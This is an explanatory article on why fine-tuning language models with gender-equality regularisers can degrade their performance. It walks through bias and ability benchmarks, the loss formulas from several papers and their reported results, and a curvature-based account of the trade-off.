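# Why fine-tuning a language model with a gender-equality regulariser can degrade its performance

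## What does it mean to fine-tune a language model for gender equality?

A language model trained on ordinary text picks up that text's associations, including those between occupations and gender. One way to weaken them is to train the model a little further with an extra term in its loss, the quantity that training reduces. This term, called a gender-equality regulariser, grows as the model treats male and female words less equally, so training also reduces that inequality. *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods of reducing gender bias tend to make a model worse at its ordinary tasks. It proposes that this method does so because the extra training may change every parameter in the model, including those that its general language ability depends on.

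### Predicting the next word

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. After "so long and thanks for", the word "all" should get a high probability and "of" a low one. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research on this subject, splits both "jeweler" and "entertainer" into two tokens, and the second token is the same in each. GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it. BERT, a 2018 Google model used just as often, is a masked model, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides.

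Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the words that actually occur get higher probabilities. The language-modelling loss measures how well this has gone. For each of the N words in a text, take the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, flip the sign, and average:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it)

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the three words of a short continuation probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4. A model that gave equal probability to four possible words at each step would have the same perplexity. If the third probability falls to 0.001 and the other two stay the same, perplexity rises from 4 to 20. Very low probabilities on a few words can therefore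 make a model's overall perplexity much worse.

Before any debiasing, Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 25.2 for the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and 14.8 for the largest (1.56 billion) on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, used a tenth of the same collection and got 30.2 for the small model. A perplexity therefore means little by itself, and the effect of debiasing has to be judged by the change from before to after, on the same text and with the same set-up. BERT has no perplexity in the strict sense, because it also sees the words after the blank. Meade and colleagues instead computed its pseudo-perplexity, which is on a different scale (about 4.5 for the untreated model).

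### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the two parts of a model

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text by predicting the next token. Fine-tuning continues training on less data for a narrower purpose. Whole-model fine-tuning can change every parameter. It moves each one in whatever direction lowers the loss, with no labels to separate parameters for gender from those for grammar.

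Researchers in this field often fine-tune the same model twice, which makes their papers easy to misread. They first fine-tune it to treat men and women more equally, with the equality term in the loss. They then fine-tune that model on a downstream task, such as spotting ungrammatical sentences, to test what it can still do.

Two parts of the model matter here, the embedding layer and the transformer layers. The embedding layer is a table with one row for each token, and each row is a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. "Nurse" gets the same row in every sentence. The transformer layers then mix information from the surrounding words into each vector, and the model uses the result to compute its probabilities for the next word. An association between nursing and women could be encoded in the row for "nurse", in what the transformer layers do with that row, or in both. Liu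 and colleagues' argument depends on distinguishing these possibilities.

### What counts as gender bias

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that recurs throughout this literature. After the opening "The nurse said that", a model gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. After "The man said that", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. The second gap is desirable because "man" specifies a gender, but "nurse" does not, and the first gap reflects the words that appear around it in the training text. Vig and colleagues measure bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. For the nurse this gives 3.1/22.4, or 0.14, where 1 would mean no bias. Liu and colleagues rescale the two probabilities to add up to one, which gives roughly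 12% "he" and 88% "she", and measure bias as the distance from one half.

Both measures compare only the probabilities of "he" and "she". About three quarters of the probability after "The nurse said that" goes to other words, and neither measure takes those words into account. A model that gave "he" and "she" a probability of one in a million each would score as perfectly fair, even though it would be very bad at predicting how the sentence continues.

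An even split is only one possible standard. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) instead compared OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with the American workforce. The researchers prompted the model to write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations, without stating the worker's gender. They tested the pre-trained model, then repeated the test after each later stage of training: fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Each stage raised the odds that the worker was a woman, to 2.3, 2.8 and finally 3.1 times those of the pre-trained model. Except in the most heavily male occupations, women appeared more often than in the labour statistics. Yet the pre-trained model's occupational stereotypes persisted.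 It seems that the overall share of women can change without weakening the association between gender and particular jobs, which is what an equality term is meant to weaken.

Most of this work treats gender as binary, usually because of the data. The labour statistics that Gadhia and colleagues used have two categories, and the datasets available to Vig and colleagues paired "he" with "she", though they added experiments with singular "they". Meade and colleagues note that most methods of reducing gender bias assume two genders. Balancing "he" against "she" does nothing to make models use neopronouns such as "xe". *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports tests of 22 language models, none of which ever produced a neopronoun unless the prompt already contained one.

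### The tests for bias

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, had American crowdworkers write sentences with a blank and three ways to fill it. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (which makes no sense). A second format offers whole follow-up sentences instead of single words. The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of items on which the model ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype, and its ideal value is 50. The language modelling score, lms, is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful option beats the meaningless one, and its ideal value is 100. A combined score, icat, multiplies the two ideas together:

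icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

The small GPT-2 had an lms of 83.6 and an ss of 56.4, for an icat of about 73. StereoSet has 16,995 items, but only about 2,000 of them concern gender, and these centre on 40 terms such as "mother" and "grandfather". StereoSet was still in use in 2026, when *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) described it as a foundational benchmark.

StereoSet treats some accurate associations as stereotypes. In "The chef made ___ food", it counts "delicious" as the stereotype and "disgusting" as the anti-stereotype, and an ideal model must favour neither, even though chefs mostly make good food. A model whose stereotype score moves towards 50 after debiasing may therefore have lost some accurate knowledge. Nadeem and colleagues concede the problem with such examples and leave it for future work.

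The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) measures associations in a model's vectors, not its probabilities. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, placed words in bland sentences such as "This is Katie" and took the model's vector for each sentence. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One of the gender tests measures whether men's names lie closer to career words and women's names closer to family words. Each name's score is its average similarity to the career words minus its average similarity to the family words. The effect size is the men's average score minus the women's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all the names, so zero means no measured association.

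SEAT is the least reliable of the tests, as May and colleagues were the first to point out. On BERT, a test linking gender to mathematics and art gave a p-value of 0.00001, while a nearly identical test with science in place of mathematics gave 0.14. Meade and colleagues later ran six gender versions of SEAT on GPT-2 and found no significant bias in any of them, although the same model favoured the stereotypical option on 63% of StereoSet's gender items. They took this as a reason to doubt SEAT, which seems right.

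Winogender tests pronoun resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) wrote its 720 sentences, which cover 60 occupations, for *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". "She" must refer to the paramedic, as would "he" or "they". If a system's answer changes with the pronoun, gender is influencing it. Of the three systems they tested, the oldest, built from hand-written rules, gave different answers for 68% of the he/she pairs, while the newest, a neural network, did so for 13%. Every sentence has a right answer, so Winogender measures accuracy as well as bias. *WinoPron* (2024) criticises the original analysis for covering only "he" and "she" and for grouping together different grammatical forms of a pronoun, such as "he" and "him".

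A model can pass any of these tests and still be biased. Rudinger et al. and May et al. warn that their tests can reveal bias but cannot establish its absence, and Meade et al. say the same of StereoSet.

### The tests for ability

Perplexity and StereoSet's lms both measure how well a model predicts text. For anything beyond that, researchers in this field mostly turn to GLUE, a suite of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled from existing datasets. Taking the test involves another round of fine-tuning, on the training examples of each task. Three of the tasks come up repeatedly in arguments about debiasing:

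| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples | Test examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation (guessing scores 0) |
| RTE | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow when a noun replaces its ambiguous pronoun? | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

These are small compared with MNLI, the largest GLUE task, which has 393,000 training examples. WNLI's test set has 146 examples, so a single answer changes the score by 0.7 of a percentage point. The overall GLUE score is a plain average over tasks, so those 146 examples count for as much as MNLI's 20,000. Wang and colleagues also point out that some sentences in WNLI's development set, the portion with public answers on which researchers usually report, occur in the training set with the opposite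 answer. A model that memorises its training examples gets those wrong and can score worse than random guessing.

### Why a bias score needs a performance score beside it

A model that answers StereoSet at random picks the stereotype over the anti-stereotype half the time, so its stereotype score is 50, the ideal. Meade and colleagues use this case to show that a treated model may improve its bias score simply by becoming a worse language model.

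Among the models that Nadeem and colleagues compared, none of which had been debiased, better prediction was correlated with more stereotyping. The base version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, came closest to the ideal stereotype score, at 50.5, but had one of the lowest language modelling scores, 68.2. The large GPT-2 had a stereotype score of 60.1 and a language modelling score of 88.3. The comparison covers only a handful of models with different designs and training texts, so it cannot show that the two scores must rise and fall together. It does show why a drop in the stereotype score is ambiguous, since the model may have lost the stereotype or just become worse at processing the sentence.

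The combined score only partly resolves this. The random model has an lms of 50 and an ss of 50, for an icat of 50. A model that never picks the meaningless option but picks the stereotype three times out of four has an lms of 100 and an ss of 75, and its icat is also 50. Because such different models can get the same icat, lms and ss have to be read separately, with perplexity or a downstream task as a further check.

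Does fine-tuning with an equality term reduce gender bias but also make the model less capable? If so, why?

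## What does a gender-equality term penalise, and what did it cost in the first experiments?

Two equality terms, each from a 2019 paper, set the pattern for later ones. One penalises a model for giving male and female words unequal probabilities, and the other penalises gender information in the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as "doctor". Both groups trained small models from scratch, so their results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers were still applying penalties on word probabilities to much larger models in 2026.

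### A penalty on word probabilities

Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, add an equality term to the language-modelling loss. At each position t in the training text, its value is

equality term(t) = (1/G) × Σ |log( p(fᵢ) / p(mᵢ) )|

Here fᵢ and mᵢ are the female and male words of pair i, such as "actress" and "actor", and p(fᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to fᵢ as the next word. G is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over all of them. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a preference for either word counts. The total loss is

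loss = (1/T) × Σ [ language-modelling loss(t) + λ × equality term(t) ]

where T is the number of positions in the text and λ is the equality weight. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training.

The researchers took their list of 223 word pairs from earlier work. The term compares words only within a pair, so it pushes "congressman" and "congresswoman" towards equal probabilities, and does the same for "actor" and "actress". It does not directly change how likely the model is to mention politicians rather than actors.

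The formula becomes simpler once it is written in terms of logits, the raw scores that a model computes for every word in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v)

The two words of a pair share the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio:

log( p(f) / p(m) ) = z_f − z_m

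The equality term is the average distance between the two logits of each pair. The slope of a distance is the same whether the distance is 5 or 0.05, so training pulls the two logits together with constant force until they meet. With a squared distance, the pull would weaken as the gap closed.

The formula does not depend on the context or on which word actually comes next. With the probabilities in Vig and colleagues' example, the absolute log ratio between "she" and "he" is 2.0 after "The nurse said that" and 2.6 after "The man said that". The equality term therefore penalises the correct inference from "man" more heavily than the stereotype about nurses. It also applies where neither word could plausibly occur, because a ratio of ten to one incurs the same penalty whether the probabilities are 10% and 1% or a thousand times smaller. Qian and colleagues recognised the problem with context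 and left a version that would penalise only biased mentions to future work.

The equality term has only a weak effect at any single position. With 223 pairs and λ = 1, its gradient on each paired word's logit has a magnitude of 1/223, or about 0.0045. The language-modelling loss pushes down the logit of every word that did not come next, with a gradient equal to the probability the model gave that word. For a rare word such as "congresswoman", that probability is nearly always below 0.0045, so the equality term outweighs the language-modelling loss. "He" and "she" often have probabilities of several per cent, so the language-modelling loss affects them much more strongly. A small λ should therefore equalise the rare pairs and leave the pronouns mostly unchanged.

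### What it cost

Qian and colleagues tested the term on an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time and was common before transformers. Theirs had two layers of 300 units. They initialised it with ready-made word vectors and trained the rest from scratch on 5% of a collection of *Daily Mail* articles, about 8.25 million tokens.

The first experiments measured bias in several ways. Occupation bias was the average absolute log ratio between the model's probabilities for the female and male word of each pair, after openings such as "The doctor is a". Co-occurrence bias was based on how often each neutral word appeared near male and near female words in 10,000 documents of 500 words written by each model. Zero is ideal on both measures.

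| Training | Perplexity | Occupation bias | Co-occurrence bias | Male words per female word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (λ = 0) | 117.8 | 1.447 | 0.531 | 1.42 |
| λ = 0.01 | 118.6 | 0.111 | 0.492 | 1.45 |
| λ = 0.1 | 118.7 | 0.013 | 0.459 | 1.46 |
| λ = 0.5 | 120.3 | 0.000 | 0.312 | 1.25 |
| λ = 0.8 | 119.8 | 0.001 | 0.226 | 1.10 |
| λ = 1 | 121.0 | 0.000 | 0.218 | 1.05 |
| λ = 2 | 123.2 | 0.000 | 0.221 | 1.02 |
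| CDA | 118.0 | 0.703 | 0.208 | 1.04 |
| CDA and λ = 0.5 | 118.0 | 0.000 | 0.205 | 1.01 |

Perplexity rose by 2.7% at λ = 1 and by 4.6% at λ = 2. Qian and colleagues conclude that bias trades off against perplexity, though they call the increase slight. Perplexity did not rise at every step (it was lower at λ = 0.8 than at λ = 0.5), but the paper gives only one figure per setting, so a difference of half a point may be due to chance.

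The zeros for occupation bias mostly confirm that training minimised the equality term, which penalises the same log ratio that this measure uses. Co-occurrence bias is better evidence of reduced bias because it is measured on text the model generated. It fell by 59% at λ = 1 and did not improve further at λ = 2, while perplexity kept rising.

At λ = 0.1, occupation bias had fallen by 99%, but the model still wrote 1.46 male words for every female one, slightly more than before. This would follow from the arithmetic above if the regulariser had evened out the rare pairs but not the pronouns, since the occupation measure gives "he" and "she" no more weight than any other pair.

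CDA, by contrast, changes the training text and leaves the loss unchanged. For every "My sister said that she" it adds "My brother said that he", so each occupation appears equally often with both genders, but the model can still learn that "she" follows "sister". In this experiment, CDA barely raised perplexity and left about half of the occupation bias. Combining it with the equality term at λ = 0.5 removed the rest, with a perplexity of 118.0, compared with 120.3 for the same λ without CDA.

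Qian and colleagues do not explain why the combination degraded performance so little. Perhaps the two parts of the loss conflict less on balanced text, which no longer rewards the model for expecting "she" after "nurse". CDA may also have helped by doubling the amount of training text. Either way, how much an equality term degrades performance depends on the text used with it as well as on λ. CDA can still do harm, however. In *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning pre-trained models on gender-swapped news text caused about as much forgetting as fine-tuning them on the original text.

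All these methods need a list of gendered pairs, a weakness that *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) also notes. Qian and colleagues give the example of "pregnant", which is associated with one gender but has no counterpart to balance it against.

### A penalty on word vectors

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, apply the penalty to the embedding layer instead of the output. They assume that some directions in the space of word vectors encode gender, and they penalise the vector for a neutral word if it extends along them.

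They find those directions from pairs of gendered words, such as "man" and "woman". For each pair, they subtract one word's vector from the other's and halve the result. This largely cancels what the two words share, such as being human and adult, so the remaining difference should mostly concern gender. They stack these difference vectors as the rows of a matrix C and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the rows vary most, in order of importance. They keep enough of the leading directions to account for half the variation. These directions form the columns of a matrix B and define the gender subspace.

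If N is the matrix whose rows are the vectors of the neutral words, the penalty is

λ × ‖NB‖²

Multiplying N by B gives each neutral word's projection onto the gender subspace, or how far its vector extends along each gender direction. The double bars with the square mean that these numbers are squared and added up. If there were a single gender direction and the vector for "nurse" extended 0.6 along it, "nurse" would contribute 0.36 to the sum. Halving the projection would cut the contribution to 0.09 and halve the pull, so unlike Qian and colleagues' term, this penalty pulls less as the projection shrinks. The vectors change during training, so Bordia and Bowman update both matrices at every step.

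They trained a three-layer LSTM with 1,150 units per layer separately on three collections of text. They again measured bias by co-occurrence in text the model generated, using the average absolute log ratio of a word's frequency near female words to its frequency near male words, where "near" means within ten words on either side.

| Training text | Best λ | Bias with no penalty | Bias at best λ | Bias at λ = 1 | Perplexity with no penalty | Perplexity at best λ | Perplexity at λ = 1 |
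|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 62.6 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 118.0 | 116.2 | 120.6 |

Above the best λ, bias increased again, and at λ = 1 it was worse on all three collections than with no penalty. Bordia and Bowman attribute this to the model becoming unstable. They also report a trade-off between bias and perplexity, reasoning that perplexity must rise because an unbiased model predicts male and female words with equal probability. Their figures support this only weakly. At the best λ, perplexity barely changed on two collections and improved on the third, and on Penn Treebank it was almost the same at λ = 1 as at λ = 0.

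The bias results are also less consistent than they appear in the table. Bordia and Bowman used a second measure, which counts gendered words at any distance but gives distant ones less weight. On WikiText-2, bias by this measure also fell at the best λ. On CNN/Daily Mail, it rose from 0.43 to 0.79 at the λ that did best on the ten-word measure, and on Penn Treebank it rose from 2.23 to 2.56.

A language model of this kind has input embeddings, in its embedding layer, and output embeddings, which it uses to compute the logits. Bordia and Bowman write, without giving a figure, that perplexity "shoots up" by much more when they penalised both at once than when they penalised either alone. This is the clearest sign of damage in the paper, and it led them to report results only for the input embeddings.

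Qian and colleagues applied this penalty to their own model for comparison. Perplexity fell from 117.8 to 114.4 and co-occurrence bias from 0.531 to 0.381, but occupation bias rose from 1.447 to 1.861. They took the improvement in perplexity as a sign that the penalty acts as a mild general regulariser, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. They also cite Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg's finding that stereotypically male and female words still cluster together after their projection onto the gender direction is removed, so a small projection doesn't guarantee that a word's vector is neutral.

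The 2019 experiments provide limited evidence about fine-tuning because neither model had been pre-trained as a language model. Catastrophic forgetting of pre-trained abilities therefore could not have caused any increase in perplexity. The likely cause is the conflict between the equality term and the language-modelling loss. Neither group of researchers tested a downstream task. Other researchers later adapted both penalties to DialoGPT, a pre-trained conversation model, where forgetting is possible.

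### Later penalties

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, groups equality terms by whether they act on a model's vectors, its attention weights (which set how much each word draws on the others) or its predicted probabilities. Researchers usually add these terms to the original training loss, or to another term that keeps the model close to its earlier state.

Orthogonality losses extend Bordia and Bowman's idea to pre-trained models. Masahiro Kaneko and Danushka Bollegala's 2021 version penalises the squared dot product between a gendered word's average vector and a neutral word's vector, which is zero when the two are at right angles. The penalty uses the vectors the model computes for a word in a particular sentence, so it acts on the transformer layers as well as the embedding layer. Other terms directly pull together the vectors of paired words such as "he"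 and "she". *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a penalty on vector similarity so strong that its designers used a sentiment classifier to weaken it.

In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the model's internal vectors, and the model's loss rises when the adversary succeeds. This method needs no formula for gender. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, point out that such methods often depend on a particular task with labelled examples, which makes them awkward to use with a general-purpose model.

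Another family compares the model's predictions for two inputs that differ only in gender, such as "This young woman works as a" and "This young man works as a". The usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the two sets of predictions, measures how far each is from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log( P(w) / M(w) ) + ½ Σ Q(w) log( Q(w) / M(w) ), where M = (P + Q) / 2

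Suppose the model gives "nurse" 80% and "doctor" 20% after the first opening, and the reverse after the second. The average prediction is 50% for each word, and the divergence is 0.19. Identical predictions would give zero, and the maximum is log 2, or 0.69, whereas Qian and colleagues' term has no upper limit.

This term does not penalise "she" after "my sister", because it compares predictions across different contexts, not the two words within one context. But it treats any difference between the two sets of predictions as bias, so it penalises a model for expecting "pregnant" more often after "woman" than after "man".

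### Equality terms on larger models

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, fine-tuned several models on the Jensen–Shannon divergence alone, with no language-modelling loss. In the largest, Meta's LLaMA-2 (2023), the StereoSet score for gender fell from 70.6 to 55.5, where 50 is ideal, while the GLUE average fell only from 52.3 to 52.0. The GLUE average fell from 73.2 to 72.7 for GPT-2 and from 79.2 to 79.1 for BERT. The researchers concede that their method cannot distinguish stereotypes from harmless associations, such as that between Christians and churches.

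Arzaghi and colleagues return to comparing two words in one context, but they square the difference between the probabilities themselves:

gap penalty = ( p(stereotypical answer) − p(anti-stereotypical answer) )²

For example, the answers to "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" are "women" and "men". This penalty shrinks as the gap closes and is tiny when both answers are improbable, so it avoids two peculiarities of the 2019 log ratio. The researchers apply it only to questions that leave gender open. They combine it with three other terms: one lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer, one raises the probability of the other answer, and one penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on unrelated prompts.

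They fine-tuned every parameter of Llama-3.1, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. The gap between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers' shares of the probability fell from 0.560 to 0.059, while perplexity on WikiText-2 rose only from 9.452 to 9.459. Perplexity improved slightly on two smaller models, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. Without the equality term, which penalises the gap, the same procedure overshot badly on the smaller models, and Gemma-2 assigned almost all of the probability to the anti-stereotypical answer. Here the equality term made training more stable, and fine-tuning the whole model barely harmed perplexity.

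Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, got a less favourable result on older models. They fine-tuned all the parameters of two sizes of BERT and the more compact DistilBERT, penalising the divergence between a model's gender split for each profession and an even split. The training objective had no language-modelling term. Fine-tuning removed over 98% of the measured bias, but the loss on ordinary text rose by 2.3% to 14.5%, with the largest increase in the largest model.

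For comparison, the experiments also included an earlier method that equalises attention to male and female words. It removed nearly as much bias, but raised BERT's loss from about 0.44 to 10.8. Guessing uniformly among BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.3, so the treated model could no longer fill in blanks. Equality terms that reduce measured bias by similar amounts can therefore do very different amounts of damage to a model's performance.

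Shrestha and Srinivasan also trained models towards the actual shares of men and women in American professions. With their main penalty, this raised the largest BERT's loss by more than 50%. When they added a language-modelling term, its loss on Wikipedia text rose by about 22%. On Llama-3.1, where they trained only a small set of added parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 12.5 to 12.6. They had no reason to train that model towards an even split, because by their measure it already had one. Arzaghi and colleagues found a large gender gap in a model of the same name and size, but they used a different measure. Shrestha and Srinivasan compared the model's loss on whole sentences about professions, while Arzaghi and colleagues compared the probabilities of "women" and "men" as answers to a question about money.

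In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) add a special token for each gender to the vocabulary, and the model picks one before it writes about a worker. A divergence penalty trains the probabilities of those tokens towards the split the user wants, while a separate loss trains the model to write text that matches the token. For British occupations and an even target, the average error of Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, fell from 0.308 to 0.046. Because the penalty applies only to the new tokens, not to ordinary words, it doesn't train the model to treat "he" and "she" as equally likely in the middle of a sentence.

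## How can a penalty on a few words disturb the rest of the model?

Qian and colleagues' equality term covers 223 pairs of words, while GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Such a term can do direct damage because it rewards pronoun probabilities that do not match the text. It can also do indirect damage, because the parameters that produce "he" and "she" also help to produce every other word, and the fine-tuning text may be too narrow to show the harm of changing them. Liu and colleagues' explanation concerns only the indirect damage, since a model with most of its parameters frozen would still have to predict pronouns less accurately.

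### Less accurate predictions of gendered words

Suppose that in ordinary text 80% of the pronouns after "nurse" are "she" and 20% are "he". A model that predicts exactly these shares has an average loss per pronoun of

−0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.50

in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. A model that predicts 50% for each has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, whichever pronoun comes next. Equality therefore costs 0.19 nats per pronoun. The equalised model does better on every "he" (0.69 instead of 1.61) and worse on every "she" (0.69 instead of 0.22), but "she" comes up four times as often.

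No training method can avoid this drop in prediction accuracy, because it follows from the aim of giving both genders equal probability. The drop does depend on the text, and there would be none if half the nurses in it were men, because an even split would then be the best prediction.

Averaged over all words, the increase in loss from the affected pronouns is tiny. *Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization* (Wang, Cheng and Henao, 2023) cites a count of five text collections in which only 1.6% of sentences related to gender. If each of those sentences had 20 tokens and one affected pronoun, the average loss would rise by 0.00015 nats per token and perplexity by 0.015%. Qian and colleagues measured a 2.7% rise in perplexity at λ = 1, which corresponds to 0.026 nats per token. Stereotyped pronouns alone could explain that rise only if they made up about one token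 in seven, so something else must have contributed.

One possible cause is a penalty that ignores context. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.60 and "he" 0.01 after "The pregnant woman said that". Equalising them without changing their total gives each 0.305. The next pronoun will almost certainly be "she", and the loss on that word rises from 0.51 to 1.19. This increase is three and a half times the increase per pronoun in the nurse example, and the change removes no stereotype. Arzaghi and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the penalty only to questions that leave gender open.

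Wang, Cheng and Henao encountered this problem with GPT-2. Their fairness loss reduces the mutual information between a sentence's gender (whichever it mentions more often) and the vector that the model computes at each position, so the vector contains less information about gender. They warn that a model trained on this loss alone may write "She is known for his way of being a doctor". They attribute such errors to catastrophic forgetting, though they trained only a layer that they had added on top of GPT-2 and left the pre-trained parameters unchanged. The loss itself seems enough to explain the errors, because it removes the information that the sentence is about a woman, which the vector after "She is known for" must contain for the model to choose "her" over "his".

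To address this, they made the treatment depend on context. Where a sentence had already mentioned a gender, they trained the added layer to reproduce GPT-2's original relative probabilities for gendered words. They also added a language-modelling loss on gender-neutral sentences. On prompts about 18 occupations, the ratio of the less common gender to the more common one in the generated text rose from 0.42 to 0.84, where 1 is ideal, while perplexity on WikiText-2 worsened from 29.4 to 31.4. Reproducing the original probabilities for the whole vocabulary gave a slightly worse result because it brought back some of the stereotypes.

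Theoretical work on fair classifiers helps explain why pronouns are a hard case. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) consider a classifier that must predict one feature, such as whether a candidate suits a job, without discriminating by another, such as race. They prove that the loss of accuracy depends on how closely the probabilities of the two features align. In pronoun prediction the two features are the same, because the model is predicting gender itself.

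*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) works out this extreme case. A predictor must guess a person's group, coded as 1 for women and 0 for men, but its guess may not depend on the group. A guess of y is off by 1 − y for women and by y for men, so the two errors always add up to 1. A language model under the equivalent constraint has a loss of at least 0.69 nats per pronoun on gender-balanced text, even where the previous word makes the gender clear.

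The practical lesson is to separate the associations worth removing from the rest. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) splits the extra loss that fairness causes into a sum over causal paths and compares the loss added on each path with the fairness gained. In the examples above, breaking the link from "nurse" to "she" removes a stereotype and adds 0.19 nats of loss, while breaking the link from "woman" to "she" adds 0.68 nats without removing any stereotype.

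### Shared parameters

GPT-2 computes a word's logit as the dot product of two vectors: h, which represents the text so far, and w, the word's output embedding. The gap between the logits of "she" and "he" is therefore

z_she − z_he = h · (w_she − w_he)

Training can close the gap by changing the two output embeddings or by changing h, which the model uses to compute every word's logit. Suppose that the difference w_she − w_he has length 1 and that "she" is four times as likely as "he", which makes the gap 1.39. The smallest change to h that closes the gap moves h by 1.39 in the opposite direction to w_she − w_he. If the output embedding of another word, such as "midwife", has a component of 0.3 along w_she − w_he, that word's logit falls by 0.42, which cuts its odds against an unaffected word by about a third. The transformer layers that compute h also process sentences that don't mention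 nurses, so changing those layers can alter predictions in those sentences too.

A standard approximation shows how the cost grows. Assume that pre-training ended at a minimum of the language-modelling loss, where the slope is zero. A small change Δ in the parameters then raises the loss only through its curvature:

rise in loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It describes how steeply the loss climbs in each direction away from the minimum. The equality term does have a slope at this point, because pre-training did nothing to minimise it. If g is its gradient, the bias changes by about gᵀΔ, and fine-tuning minimises

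½ ΔᵀHΔ + λgᵀΔ

Setting the derivative to zero gives HΔ = −λg, and hence

Δ = −λH⁻¹g

bias reduction = λ gᵀH⁻¹g

rise in loss = ½ λ² gᵀH⁻¹g

Doubling λ doubles the bias reduction and quadruples the rise in loss, so small corrections are cheap and large ones expensive.

In an example with invented numbers, a model has two parameters and the equality term depends equally on both, so g = (1, 1). The language-modelling loss has a curvature of 1 in the first parameter and 100 in the second. Reducing bias by 0.1 raises that loss by 0.005, reducing it by 0.2 raises the loss by 0.020, and reducing it by 0.4 raises the loss by 0.079. For the reduction of 0.2, the first parameter moves by −0.198 and the second by −0.002. The higher curvature keeps the second parameter almost still, so it doesn't need to be frozen.

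*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation for model editing, which means changing a model's answers to particular questions. It cites earlier findings that the loss of a trained network is steep in a few directions and flat in most others. If the same is true of the models used in debiasing research, there should be many ways to change how a model treats gender without much harm to its performance.

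They also point out that developers rarely train a large model to a minimum of the loss. If its slope is not zero, a small change to the model can lower the loss instead of raising it. This may be why perplexity improved slightly when Arzaghi and colleagues debiased Gemma-2 and Phi-3.

The experiments of Qian and colleagues do not follow the λ² rule. When the equality weight λ increased 200-fold, from 0.01 to 2, the rise in loss grew only about sevenfold, from 0.006 to 0.045 nats. Their model did not start from a pre-trained minimum. Even the smallest λ had also closed most of the average gap between paired words, and the quadratic rule can apply only while a gap remains.

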